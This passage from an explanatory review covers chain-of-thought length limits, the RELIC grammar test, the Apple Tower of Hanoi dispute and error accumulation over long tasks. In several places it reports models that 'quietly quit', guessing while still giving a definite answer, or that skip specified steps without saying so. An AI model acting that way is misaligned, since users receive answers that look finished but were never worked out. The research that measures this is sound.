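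The original version of this model also can't give a minimum above n + 1 tokens for any yes-or-no problem, even one that no computer can solve, because a chain of that length can copy out the entire input and then answer. After copying, one side of every cut contains the whole input, and the model doesn't limit computation on either side. The minimum for choosing the best van load is therefore no higher than the minimum for counting bits. Tomlinson and colleagues block this trick in a stricter version of the model, but they don't know whether any problem in that version needs a chain that grows faster than its input.

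Amiri and colleagues study hard attention, in which each attention head takes information from only the position with the highest score. In real models, each head takes a weighted average over many positions. With hard attention, a chain for parity has to grow at least in proportion to n. This needs a proof even though every bit matters and each head reads only one, because which position has the highest score can depend on the entire input. For instance, a single head can check whether n bits are all 1s by attending to a 0 if there is one.

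The proof by Amiri and colleagues fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to those bits. If the chain is short, fixing a limited number of further bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer, while most of the input is still free to vary. But flipping any one of the free bits changes the parity, so the answer must be wrong for some inputs. The same method shows that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to n for the median and for the middle digit of a product of two n-digit numbers. Amiri and colleagues don't discuss majority, but the method also covers it, because fixing a tenth of the bits never decides a majority.

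| Task | In TC⁰? | Minimum chain with limited information flow | Minimum chain with hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | yes | none | order n |
| Majority of n bits | yes | order n | order n |
| Graph reachability | believed not | order of the number of edges | order of the number of edges × log of the number of nodes |

Parity needs no chain in the model where the summary may be any function of the text before the cut, as long as the result is short. It needs a long chain under hard attention, which restricts how the network can compute that result. The extra logarithm for reachability appears only because Amiri and colleagues write each node's number in binary, so it isn't a real disagreement.

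For parity and majority, the number of steps a model needs depends on which simplification is closest to a real transformer, and researchers have not settled that. The case that reachability needs a chain is stronger because all three approaches suggest it, although the circuit argument depends on a conjecture and the other two proofs depend on their simplifications. All the minimum chain lengths are for the worst case, so a shorter chain must fail on some input of each large size but could still be right on most inputs of that size.

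### Following pointers by hand

Pointer chasing shows the need for serial steps most directly. Each entry in a list is itself a position in the list. You start at position 1, go to the position written there, and repeat for a given number of hops. Here is a list with eight entries:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entry | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

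Starting from position 1, the first hop gives 4, position 4 contains 7, position 7 contains 2, position 2 contains 8, and position 8 contains 3. A model can write these five hops as "4 7 2 8 3", with one token per hop and the answer last. Each token takes a single look-up because the token before it gives the position to look at. Five hops through a list of 10,000 entries would also take five tokens, so in this task the chain grows with the number of hops, not with the length of the input.

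A language model could also follow a few pointers without writing anything, by using one layer per hop. In principle, 28 layers are enough for 28 hops. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this approach has a limit. In their model, a network with ℓ layers and b look-ups per layer cannot follow 2ℓb + 3 or more hops if the list is long enough. With 28 layers and one look-up per layer, it cannot follow 59 or more.

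These results don't prove that a chain needs a token for every hop. A network that follows several pointers in each pass could write fewer tokens, so the minimum may be lower by a factor that depends on the number of layers.

### From possible chains to written ones

When these researchers prove that a certain number of steps is enough, they show that some set of weights would make a transformer carry them out, but training may not find those weights. For example, a transformer can in theory compute parity without any chain of thought, but trained ones consistently fail on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the fact that flipping any single bit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin had earlier shown that a transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely tuned that a small change does a lot of damage, and that training rarely finds such weights.

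A chain makes the task easier to learn, but it can't leave out too many steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits and chains that recorded the running parity only at every k-th bit. The models succeeded when k was about 3 or less.

The proofs also assume that the transformer makes no mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

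For the list of 100 parcels, a model could go through all 4,950 pairs and look up the best third parcel for each, much as in triplet matching. At two tokens per pair, this would take about 10,000 tokens, far below the limit of 128,000. No theorem shows that the few hundred tokens the model actually wrote were too few, or that a model with room for 10,000 will write them. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 sometimes jumped straight to a total even when they told it to count bits one at a time.

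## The view that models stop working before their budget runs out

Petty, Hu and colleagues conclude in *RELIC* (July 2026) that on hard tasks, models write a short chain of thought even when they have room for a long one. As the task grew, the models they tested first wrote more tokens and then fewer, and stayed far below their limits. Where the chain of thought was visible, it also changed from working through the rules to guessing. The researchers call this "quiet quitting" because a user who sees only the final answer gets no sign of it. On this view, the model that named the wrong trio of parcels stopped too soon. The evidence is good for three models from spring 2025 and weaker for two others whose reasoning OpenAI hides. Studies of newer models give mixed results.

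### Checking a string against a grammar

In the test, a model gets a grammar and a string and has to say whether the grammar generates the string. A grammar here is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. Petty and colleagues explain the task with a grammar of seven rules: S → A B, A → C D, B → E F, C → t43, D → t51, E → t66 and F → t72. Each rule lets you replace the symbol on the left with what is on the right. Starting from S, you get A B, then C D E F, and finally t43 t51 t66 t72.

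This grammar generates only one string, so the question is easy. With hundreds of rules, a symbol can have many possible replacements, and you need a systematic procedure. The standard one works out which symbols can produce each stretch of the string, starting with the shortest stretches:

| Length of stretch | What the procedure finds |
|---:|---|
| 1 | C produces t43, D produces t51, E produces t66, F produces t72 |
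| 2 | A produces t43 t51, B produces t66 t72, nothing produces t51 t66 |
| 3 | Nothing produces t43 t51 t66 or t51 t66 t72 |
| 4 | S produces the whole string, because A produces the first half and B the second |

S produces the whole string, so the answer is yes. If you swap the first two symbols, the answer becomes no, because no rule has D C on its right side and nothing else can produce the first half.

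To fill in the table, the procedure tries every way of splitting every stretch in two. The four-symbol string has ten splits, and a string of 50 symbols has 20,825. At each split, the procedure may have to check every rule, so the work grows as G·ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is 62.5 million elementary operations, ignoring constant factors.

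The number of tokens this takes is less certain. Petty, William Merrill and colleagues state that the chain of thought must grow at least as fast as G·ℓ^1.7 and need not grow faster than G·ℓ⁶. For 500 rules (G) and 50 symbols (ℓ), G·ℓ^1.7 is about 387,000, but this isn't a token count because it leaves out the constant factor. The square-root rule from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem gives a minimum of at most about 7,900. Both figures assume that parsing can't be done much faster, which nobody has proved.

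### Scores close to chance

The researchers generated 200 grammars at random. Each had fewer than 500 rules that replace a symbol with two others, such as A → C D, and fewer than 500 that replace a symbol with a single final one, such as C → t43. For each grammar and each length up to 50, they aimed for ten strings that the grammar generates and ten that it doesn't. Between 14 April and 1 May 2025, they ran eight models on these strings, using a smaller sample for the expensive o3 and the three open models.

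OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best, with 70.4% of its answers correct. Random guessing would score 50% on average, because the score gives equal weight to strings the grammar generates and strings it doesn't. GPT-4.1 mini reached 63.4%, ahead of the reasoning model o4-mini at 59.2%. GPT-4.1 nano and the full GPT-4.1 scored 54.1% and 53.9%, and three small open models scored between 47% and 49%.

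These averages include many easy cases. Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy dropped quickly between 5 and 15 symbols, and on the largest grammars every model was at or near chance. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes for nearly every string of 50 symbols, while GPT-4.1 answered no for most strings of any length. The test was easier than it could have been, because the strings outside the grammar were random sequences. Petty and colleagues saved near misses, made by changing a few symbols in a correct string, for stronger models.

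Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model stopped working. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) tested models on grammars of the same general type and found that accuracy fell sharply when meaningless tokens replaced familiar keywords. Symbols like t43 are meaningless too, so they may account for some of the errors. A model can also work through the whole procedure and still make a mistake. The claim that models quit depends on the token counts and on what the models wrote.

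### Fewer tokens on longer strings

A model that follows the standard procedure should write more tokens as the strings get longer. But the models' token use peaked at about 10% of the limit, at string lengths from 4 symbols for GPT-4.1 nano to 12 for o3, and then declined. Petty and colleagues set no limit for the OpenAI models, so the limit here is each model's own maximum, which is 100,000 tokens for o3.

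They then used GPT-5 to classify the chains of thought of the three GPT-4.1 models. A response counted as rule-based if it gave a full derivation of the string or a rigorous argument that none exists. It counted as heuristic if it relied on guesswork, such as accepting a string because it was long. The share of rule-based responses peaked on short strings and then dropped, at about the same lengths as the token counts did.

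In one such guess, one of the small open models, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, rejected a string because it lacked the symbol t27. The rejection was correct, but t27 is not in the grammar, so any string containing it would have been wrong.

To check the judge, the researchers classified 62 responses themselves. GPT-5 agreed with them on 83%, compared with 68% for o4-mini, which they also tried. An error rate of about one in six is unlikely to produce such a large shift in strategy, unless GPT-5 makes far more errors on long strings. GPT-5 also did not check individual steps systematically, so some of the "rule-based" responses may contain invalid derivations, which would make sound work even rarer than the figures indicate.

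The researchers had no chains of thought to classify for o3 and o4-mini. They reason that the task requires more tokens as strings get longer, but these models used fewer, and infer that the models "must be" guessing as the GPT-4.1 models did. However, there is at least one other way to save tokens. In the seven-rule grammar, every string starts with t43, so a model can correctly reject any string that starts with something else, however long it is. A long random string has more places where it can contradict the grammar, so a sound method might need fewer tokens on average for long strings than for short ones.

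But sound shortcuts can't explain the whole result. They would never reject a string that the grammar generates, and o3 and o4-mini were less accurate on those strings than on strings it doesn't generate. At least some of their answers on long strings must therefore come from something other than a correct procedure, possibly a guess or a failed attempt at the full computation.

Petty and colleagues also write that these models could succeed on the hard cases with better strategies, but they did not test this. At its peak, o3 used roughly 10,000 tokens on strings of 12 symbols, which have 286 splits, or about 35 tokens per split. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would be enough for strings of up to 25 symbols, but a string of 50 would take about 730,000. By this rough estimate, o3 stopped early on strings of 13 to 25 symbols, but would have run out of tokens on much longer ones if it had continued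 in the same way.

The prompt may have contributed to the guessing. It allowed any strategy but required the response to end in "Yes" or "No", so a model that stopped working had to give an answer instead of reporting that it had stopped.

### Longer failures in newer models

There appear to be no published RELIC results for models from mid or late 2026. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar test, but its best model is again o3, with an average accuracy of 27.8%. The newer evidence comes from other kinds of tasks.

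Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, gave models 113 research problems in mathematics and physics, most of them unsolved. They sorted the problems into four levels by their own judgement. Level 0 contains ten problems that people have already solved, and a solution to a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. All the models in the following table ran at their highest reasoning effort. It gives the average number of output tokens in failed runs, in thousands:

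| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |

Three of the five models wrote less at every step up in difficulty. GLM 5.1's output fell less steadily, and Kimi K2.6 used the most tokens on the hardest problems. The three open models (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) also switched strategy more often as problems got harder. GLM 5.1's rate rose from 1.04 to 3.00 switches per thousand tokens. Wang and colleagues think the simplest interpretation is that models drop each approach sooner when a problem is hard.

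This resembles the declines in RELIC and in the puzzle experiments that Apple researchers reported in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that models stop early. Nobody knows how many steps an unsolved problem needs, so we can't compare the tokens a model used with the number required. More than two thirds of Opus 4.6's decline occurs between levels 0 and 1, and its level 0 average comes from only seven failed runs. The models also worked much longer than those in RELIC. Even on level 3, DeepSeek V4 Pro used 43% of its 128,000-token limit.

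The second study, *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026), tested models on six kinds of grid puzzle, such as Bridges, in which the model must connect numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges. GPT-5-mini labelled 900 chains of thought from DeepSeek V3.2. In 464 of them, DeepSeek explicitly gave up, for example by stating that it could not continue or by asking for a solver program.

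These runs averaged 42,425 tokens, and the shortest had 22,305. Correct runs averaged 21,801 and other failures 34,632. If the model quit as soon as a puzzle looked hard, some of these runs would have been short, and none were. The limit was 100,000 tokens, more than twice the average for these runs, although Maniparambil and colleagues describe them as close to the token ceiling. So DeepSeek V3.2 did stop with much of its budget unused, but only after a long attempt. The researchers caution that harder puzzles lead to both longer runs and more surrenders, so the averages partly reflect difficulty.

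The TopoBench and RELIC results are compatible because TopoBench compares failed runs with successful ones, while RELIC compares harder tasks with easier ones. In Wang and colleagues' data, Opus 4.6 shows both patterns. It averaged 82,400 tokens when it failed and 43,800 when it succeeded, but its failed runs got shorter as the problems got harder. So a long response doesn't prove that the model finished the work.

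Other models keep working in proportion to the task. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew linearly with the input on tasks set by Tomlinson and colleagues. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to match brackets under a prompt that specified the algorithm and told it not to guess or skip steps. In the example printed there, the model kept a record of the open brackets throughout its reasoning. The output budget limited how long a string the researchers could test. But matching brackets takes only about one step per symbol, so it needs much less computation than parsing with a large grammar.

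### What could make a model stop

One possible cause is training that rewards short responses. Providers have a reason to train models this way, since every token costs money, and settings such as Anthropic's effort levels show that they can influence how much a model writes. Petty and colleagues report no effort level for o3 or o4-mini, so a lower setting may explain some of the early stopping in RELIC. A lower setting can't explain the decline in research mathematics, where the models ran at the highest effort. Wang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were short of time, although the prompt didn't mention a time limit. Training for brevity could have caused this, but the model could also have been imitating how people write in exams.

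*DyCon* (2026) shows that using a cue to end a model's reasoning prematurely saves many tokens but clearly lowers accuracy on hard competition problems. Because the model was forced to stop, the experiment does not explain why a model would stop by itself. A direct test would train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward for brevity, then compare their token use on the same grammars. RELIC, TopoBench and the mathematics study include no such comparison.

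A model might also have learned to estimate when further work is hopeless, in which case stopping would make some sense. Suppose o3 handled each split correctly 99.9% of the time, and a single error left its final answer with a 50% chance of being right. It would process a string of 12 symbols without error about 75% of the time, but a string of 25 symbols only about 7% of the time. On the longer string, about 91,000 tokens of work would raise its accuracy from the 50% it could get by guessing to about 54%.

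Some chains of thought read as if the model had made such an estimate. On a problem about the volume of a knot, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and then submitted a formula that it had called a guess in its reasoning. This doesn't show that an estimate of its chances made it stop, because a chain of thought doesn't necessarily reveal what caused the model's behaviour.

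In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) also looked for an estimate of this kind inside the same small DeepSeek model that rejected the string without t27. They gave it 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal numbers whether it would finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens. After 150 tokens, the best classifier scored 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

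That is a weak signal, and even this figure is probably too high, because it is the best result from 28 layers and the researchers converted any score below 0.5 to one equally far above 0.5. Their overall comparison with classifiers that used only the visible output was also not statistically significant. Even if the signal is real, the model may not use it. This model's main problem was failing to stop. At 10,000 tokens, 43.5% of its runs were still going, and only 11.5% of those were correct. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes both quitting early and running too long as a mismatch between effort and difficulty, with too much reasoning on simple problems and too little on complex ones.

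The third possible cause is that the model loses track of its own work and can't continue. RELIC contains an example from the small DeepSeek model. The model began with a sound plan, then counted 41 symbols in the string, although the string it had just copied out has 46. It then rejected the string because the second symbol didn't match one rule, without ruling out the alternatives.

Maniparambil and colleagues tested the effect of such errors directly. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 the first part of a correct solution, altered its record of the board in some cases, and let the model continue. On Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors, the altered record lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 33.0%. On Bridges, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.4%, which could be chance. Adding a move that broke the rules lowered accuracy by about 11 points on both puzzles. Losing track of the board or the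 rules therefore causes failures. The researchers measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether it also makes the model give up.

They also tried the reverse and let a program keep track of the board. With the full set of tools, accuracy on 50 hard Bridges puzzles rose from 40% to 50%, while average token use fell from 25,640 to 17,571. Five more solved puzzles out of 50 could be luck. Bridges is also the puzzle on which DeepSeek V3.2 gave up least often, so it is a poor test of whether better tracking would stop the model from giving up. When the researchers used the prompt to tell the model to plan, backtrack or check its answer, it solved between 24% and 30% of the hard puzzles, compared with 40% without the advice.

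## The view that the format of the test sets the limit

A flawed test can make a model appear to lack computation. The test may require an answer longer than the response limit, include problems without a solution, or forbid the model from running a program that would solve the problem. On this view, the model that named the wrong trio of parcels might have named the right one if its user had let it write and run a few lines of code. The best-known dispute is over puzzles that Apple researchers gave to reasoning models in 2025. The researchers' critics were right about the largest puzzles, but the models also failed on much smaller ones.

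### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles of adjustable size. In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

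In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers have to swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers tested the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with a smaller distilled version of R1. They ran each puzzle size 25 times and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. Solutions that were longer than necessary still counted as correct, but a single illegal move meant the whole answer counted as wrong.

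On the smallest puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek without a chain of thought matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to nearly zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, so the number of moves alone did not determine the result.

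The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as accuracy approached zero, although most runs were well below the token limit. The decline was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. RELIC later showed the same pattern with grammars.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt, written as pseudocode (a program in near-English), so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding a solution.

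The Tower of Hanoi result supports this, because the pseudocode gives the recursive method described above. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence, because its pseudocode describes a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it literally would slide one red checker after another until no legal move was left, and then have to backtrack. The model still had to find the solution, so this experiment doesn't separate finding a solution from executing it.

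### A reply that began as a joke

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment dated 10 June 2025, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. By his count, writing down one move takes about 10 tokens. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens, which is about five times the 64,000-token limit in Apple's experiments. That limit has room for the moves of 12 disks but not of 13. Even Claude Fable 5.2's limit of 128,000 tokens has room for only 13. In its prompt, Apple also told the models to include the complete list of moves in both their reasoning and their answer. A model that obeyed would need about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, even if it wrote nothing else.

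Lawsen's second objection concerns River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen writes that the models got zero points for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", though he gives no example of a model that did so.

He also cites a replication by a Twitter user, in which models stopped listing moves partway through with remarks such as "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Such a response is incomplete, but it isn't a guess, because the reader can see from the remark that moves are missing. A scoring program that looks only for a finished list can't distinguish it from an answer full of illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues write that they analysed only responses in the requested format. That should have excluded answers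 without a list, but perhaps not those with a shortened one.

Lawsen asked four models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, which tests whether they know the method without requiring them to write out the moves. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer. He gives no accuracy figures and concedes in a footnote that he ran too few trials for a reliable statistical result. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are also so common that the models may have recalled one from their training data. The test shows that a model can provide a correct method for 15 disks, but not that it can carry out the 32,767 moves in the solution.

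A bigger problem for the comment, which Lawsen acknowledges, is that most models failed before nine disks, far below the size at which the list would exceed the token limit. An earlier version assumed that models write out the complete list again at each step of their reasoning, which would put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon. This is no longer an objection about the token limit itself, and it is close to the view that models stop before their budget runs out.

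Lawsen never meant the comment as serious research. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that readers had taken at face value. Claude Opus did most of the writing, according to the comment's acknowledgements. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses it as "an error-ridden joke". But the comment's origin doesn't determine whether its argument is correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks.

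They maintain that this doesn't affect their main findings, because the models failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the list has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. The first error typically came after 40 to 50 moves. With ten disks, it came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. A model that merely shortens its answer would write correct moves until it stops, so an illegal move that early is a real mistake.

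Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, likewise stresses that the models failed with only eight disks. He also rejects the defence that people make mistakes on such puzzles too, arguing that people often fail because they run out of memory, and that a language model with gigabytes of memory shouldn't have the same excuse. The comparison is misleading because most of those gigabytes hold the model's parameters, which don't change while it works on a puzzle and so can't record where the disks are. But a model can look back at the moves it has written out, so Marcus is right that the failure with eight disks needs some other explanation. He continued the argument in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, which prompted the software developer Simon Willison to describe Apple's experiments as a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose failings in language models.

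Later work partly supports both sides. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues published a follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). It shows that performance varies substantially with the design and complexity of the task, according to Panda, Kadasi and colleagues in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026).

### Small errors over many moves

Under this test format, one wrong move also makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its probability of completing T steps without an error is then p^T. For 10,000 steps, this is 37% if p is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% if p is 0.999. Lawsen includes both figures in his comment but objects that the formula ignores a model's ability to recognise its limits and adapt.

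The next table applies the formula to Tower of Hanoi. It uses Lawsen's figure of 10 tokens per move and two possible accuracies per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the list | No errors at 99.33% per move | No errors at 99.99% per move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 66% |
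| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | 4% |

The figure of 99.33% is calculated from DeepSeek-R1's results. R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of runs and collapsed at nine. (With 25 runs, every percentage would be a multiple of four, so 18.2% probably means 4 out of 22, after the researchers removed some responses for their format.) If R1 kept the same accuracy per move, it would solve nine disks in only 3% of runs, and would have almost an even chance of never succeeding in about two dozen runs. The sudden collapse therefore doesn't require any change in how the model works. But the estimate is based on only four successes, so the real accuracy per move could be noticeably higher or lower.

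Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation. The software around a model normally picks the next token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, which makes the software always pick the token with the highest score. The collapse remained, and in Tower of Hanoi it came one disk earlier, so unlucky picks are not the main cause. But errors can still accumulate without randomness, since the token with the highest score may be wrong at one move in 150.

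Other results are harder to explain with a constant error rate, which should put the first mistake after about the same number of moves in any long puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th with 12. Two runs could easily differ that much, but averages over 25 runs should be closer. River Crossing is a clearer exception, because a model with 99.33% accuracy per move would complete the 11 moves for three pairs 93% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed by the fourth.

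The length of the solution can't explain that failure. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the next move in Tower of Hanoi takes little work to find, while finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that training also matters, since larger River Crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web. A model that has seen few solutions has to search for one, and an early wrong choice may not show until several moves later.

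### Long tasks with short answers

Tower of Hanoi needs both a long computation and a long answer. If the length of the answer were the main obstacle, models should do much better on tasks that need a long computation but have a single number as the answer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −40, the total after both words is −28.

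If a model's accuracy on each step is a constant p, it should have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a small gain in accuracy on a short test can mean a large gain on a long one.

The models did worse than a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would predict, because their accuracy fell from turn to turn. When they had to give each new total without a chain of thought, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, compared with 86% at a constant 99%.

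To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made new ones, which contradicts the assumption in p^T that errors are independent. Larger models were less affected by the length of the text, but no less affected by the errors in it.

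A chain of thought removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong, possibly because their reasoning never referred to those answers. Clearing the history from the prompt also helped models that answered directly.

The researchers then gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy per word would be about 99.99%. Several large models without a chain of thought could not reach 80% accuracy on lists longer than six words.

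These figures do not measure serial steps, because a network can do much of a long addition in parallel. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and propose more sequential tasks for future tests. The models tested also date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

Panda and colleagues set a task that is harder to do in parallel. The prompt defines a series of values, each calculated from two earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the model must return the last. They tested 15 models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on procedures of 5 to 95 steps. The average share of correct answers fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. It was also 24 points lower when a step could use any of the last seven values instead of only the most recent ones.

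This decline is much slower than p^T predicts. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps corresponds to about 91% per step, and at that rate a model would complete 95 steps about once in 6,500 attempts. But an average over many models and procedures doesn't have to follow the formula, even if every model does. Suppose a fifth of the cases are so easy that the model always succeeds, and the rest have a success rate of 54% at 5 steps. The average is then 63% at 5 steps and still 20% at 95, although the model almost never succeeds on the difficult cases at that length.

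Some of the errors also had little to do with following steps. Multiplication can produce values above 10¹⁹⁰ in this test, and accuracy was 35 points lower for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. Panda and colleagues found that large values don't explain the whole decline, but their size makes it hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the number of steps.

Another part of the decline comes from missing answers. The models had to put their result between two tags, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell by 25 points between 5 and 95 steps. Accuracy fell by 43 points, so missing answers could account for more than half of the drop. When an answer is missing, the user can at least tell that something went wrong.

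The remaining failures are harder to notice. On longer procedures, the models more often wrote fewer steps than the prompt specified but still gave an answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often answered near the start of its output, without showing the intermediate steps. The models almost never corrected a wrong answer. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models, so these rates may not apply to those models. But a limit on answer length can't explain the failures, because the answer was one number and the models had at least 32,768 tokens to find it.

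### One move per call

A long task doesn't have to fit into one response. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The same model accepted nearly every long string in RELIC.

In their system, the model makes only one move per call. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes both to the next call. No call contains the full history of moves, so that history can't fill up the prompt or lead the model to repeat old mistakes.

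Splitting the task is not enough by itself. With an accuracy of 99.9% per move, the chance of a million moves without an error is practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model answer each question several times and accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors produce the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the correct move wins with probability

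p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.999, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, and the system would complete all 1,048,575 moves about 35% of the time. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of completing the puzzle to 99.9%. The researchers used a lead of three, which required at least three million calls, and the system made no mistakes.

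The effect of majority voting depends on how much of the task each vote covers. Sinha and colleagues found that voting over whole responses only slightly lengthened the tasks a model could complete. Long answers with different mistakes don't match each other, and few long answers may be entirely correct. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the cost of a reliable solution grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

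The formula assumes that the errors in different votes are independent, but the model repeatedly made errors on some positions, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. However, if the model gives the same wrong move in more than half of its answers, additional votes make that move more likely to win.

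A system that discards the history also can't detect earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same kind of splitting for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and each call again receives only the current position. If an earlier call made a legal but unhelpful move, the next call has no record of it.

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. They state that their experiment tests the execution of clear instructions, not the ability to discover a method. Someone splitting up a contract review or a delivery plan would first have to find suitable steps, each with an answer that the program can compare across votes. When that is possible, the response budget limits only each call, and the total length of the work depends on how many calls the user will pay for.

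### Letting a processor take the steps

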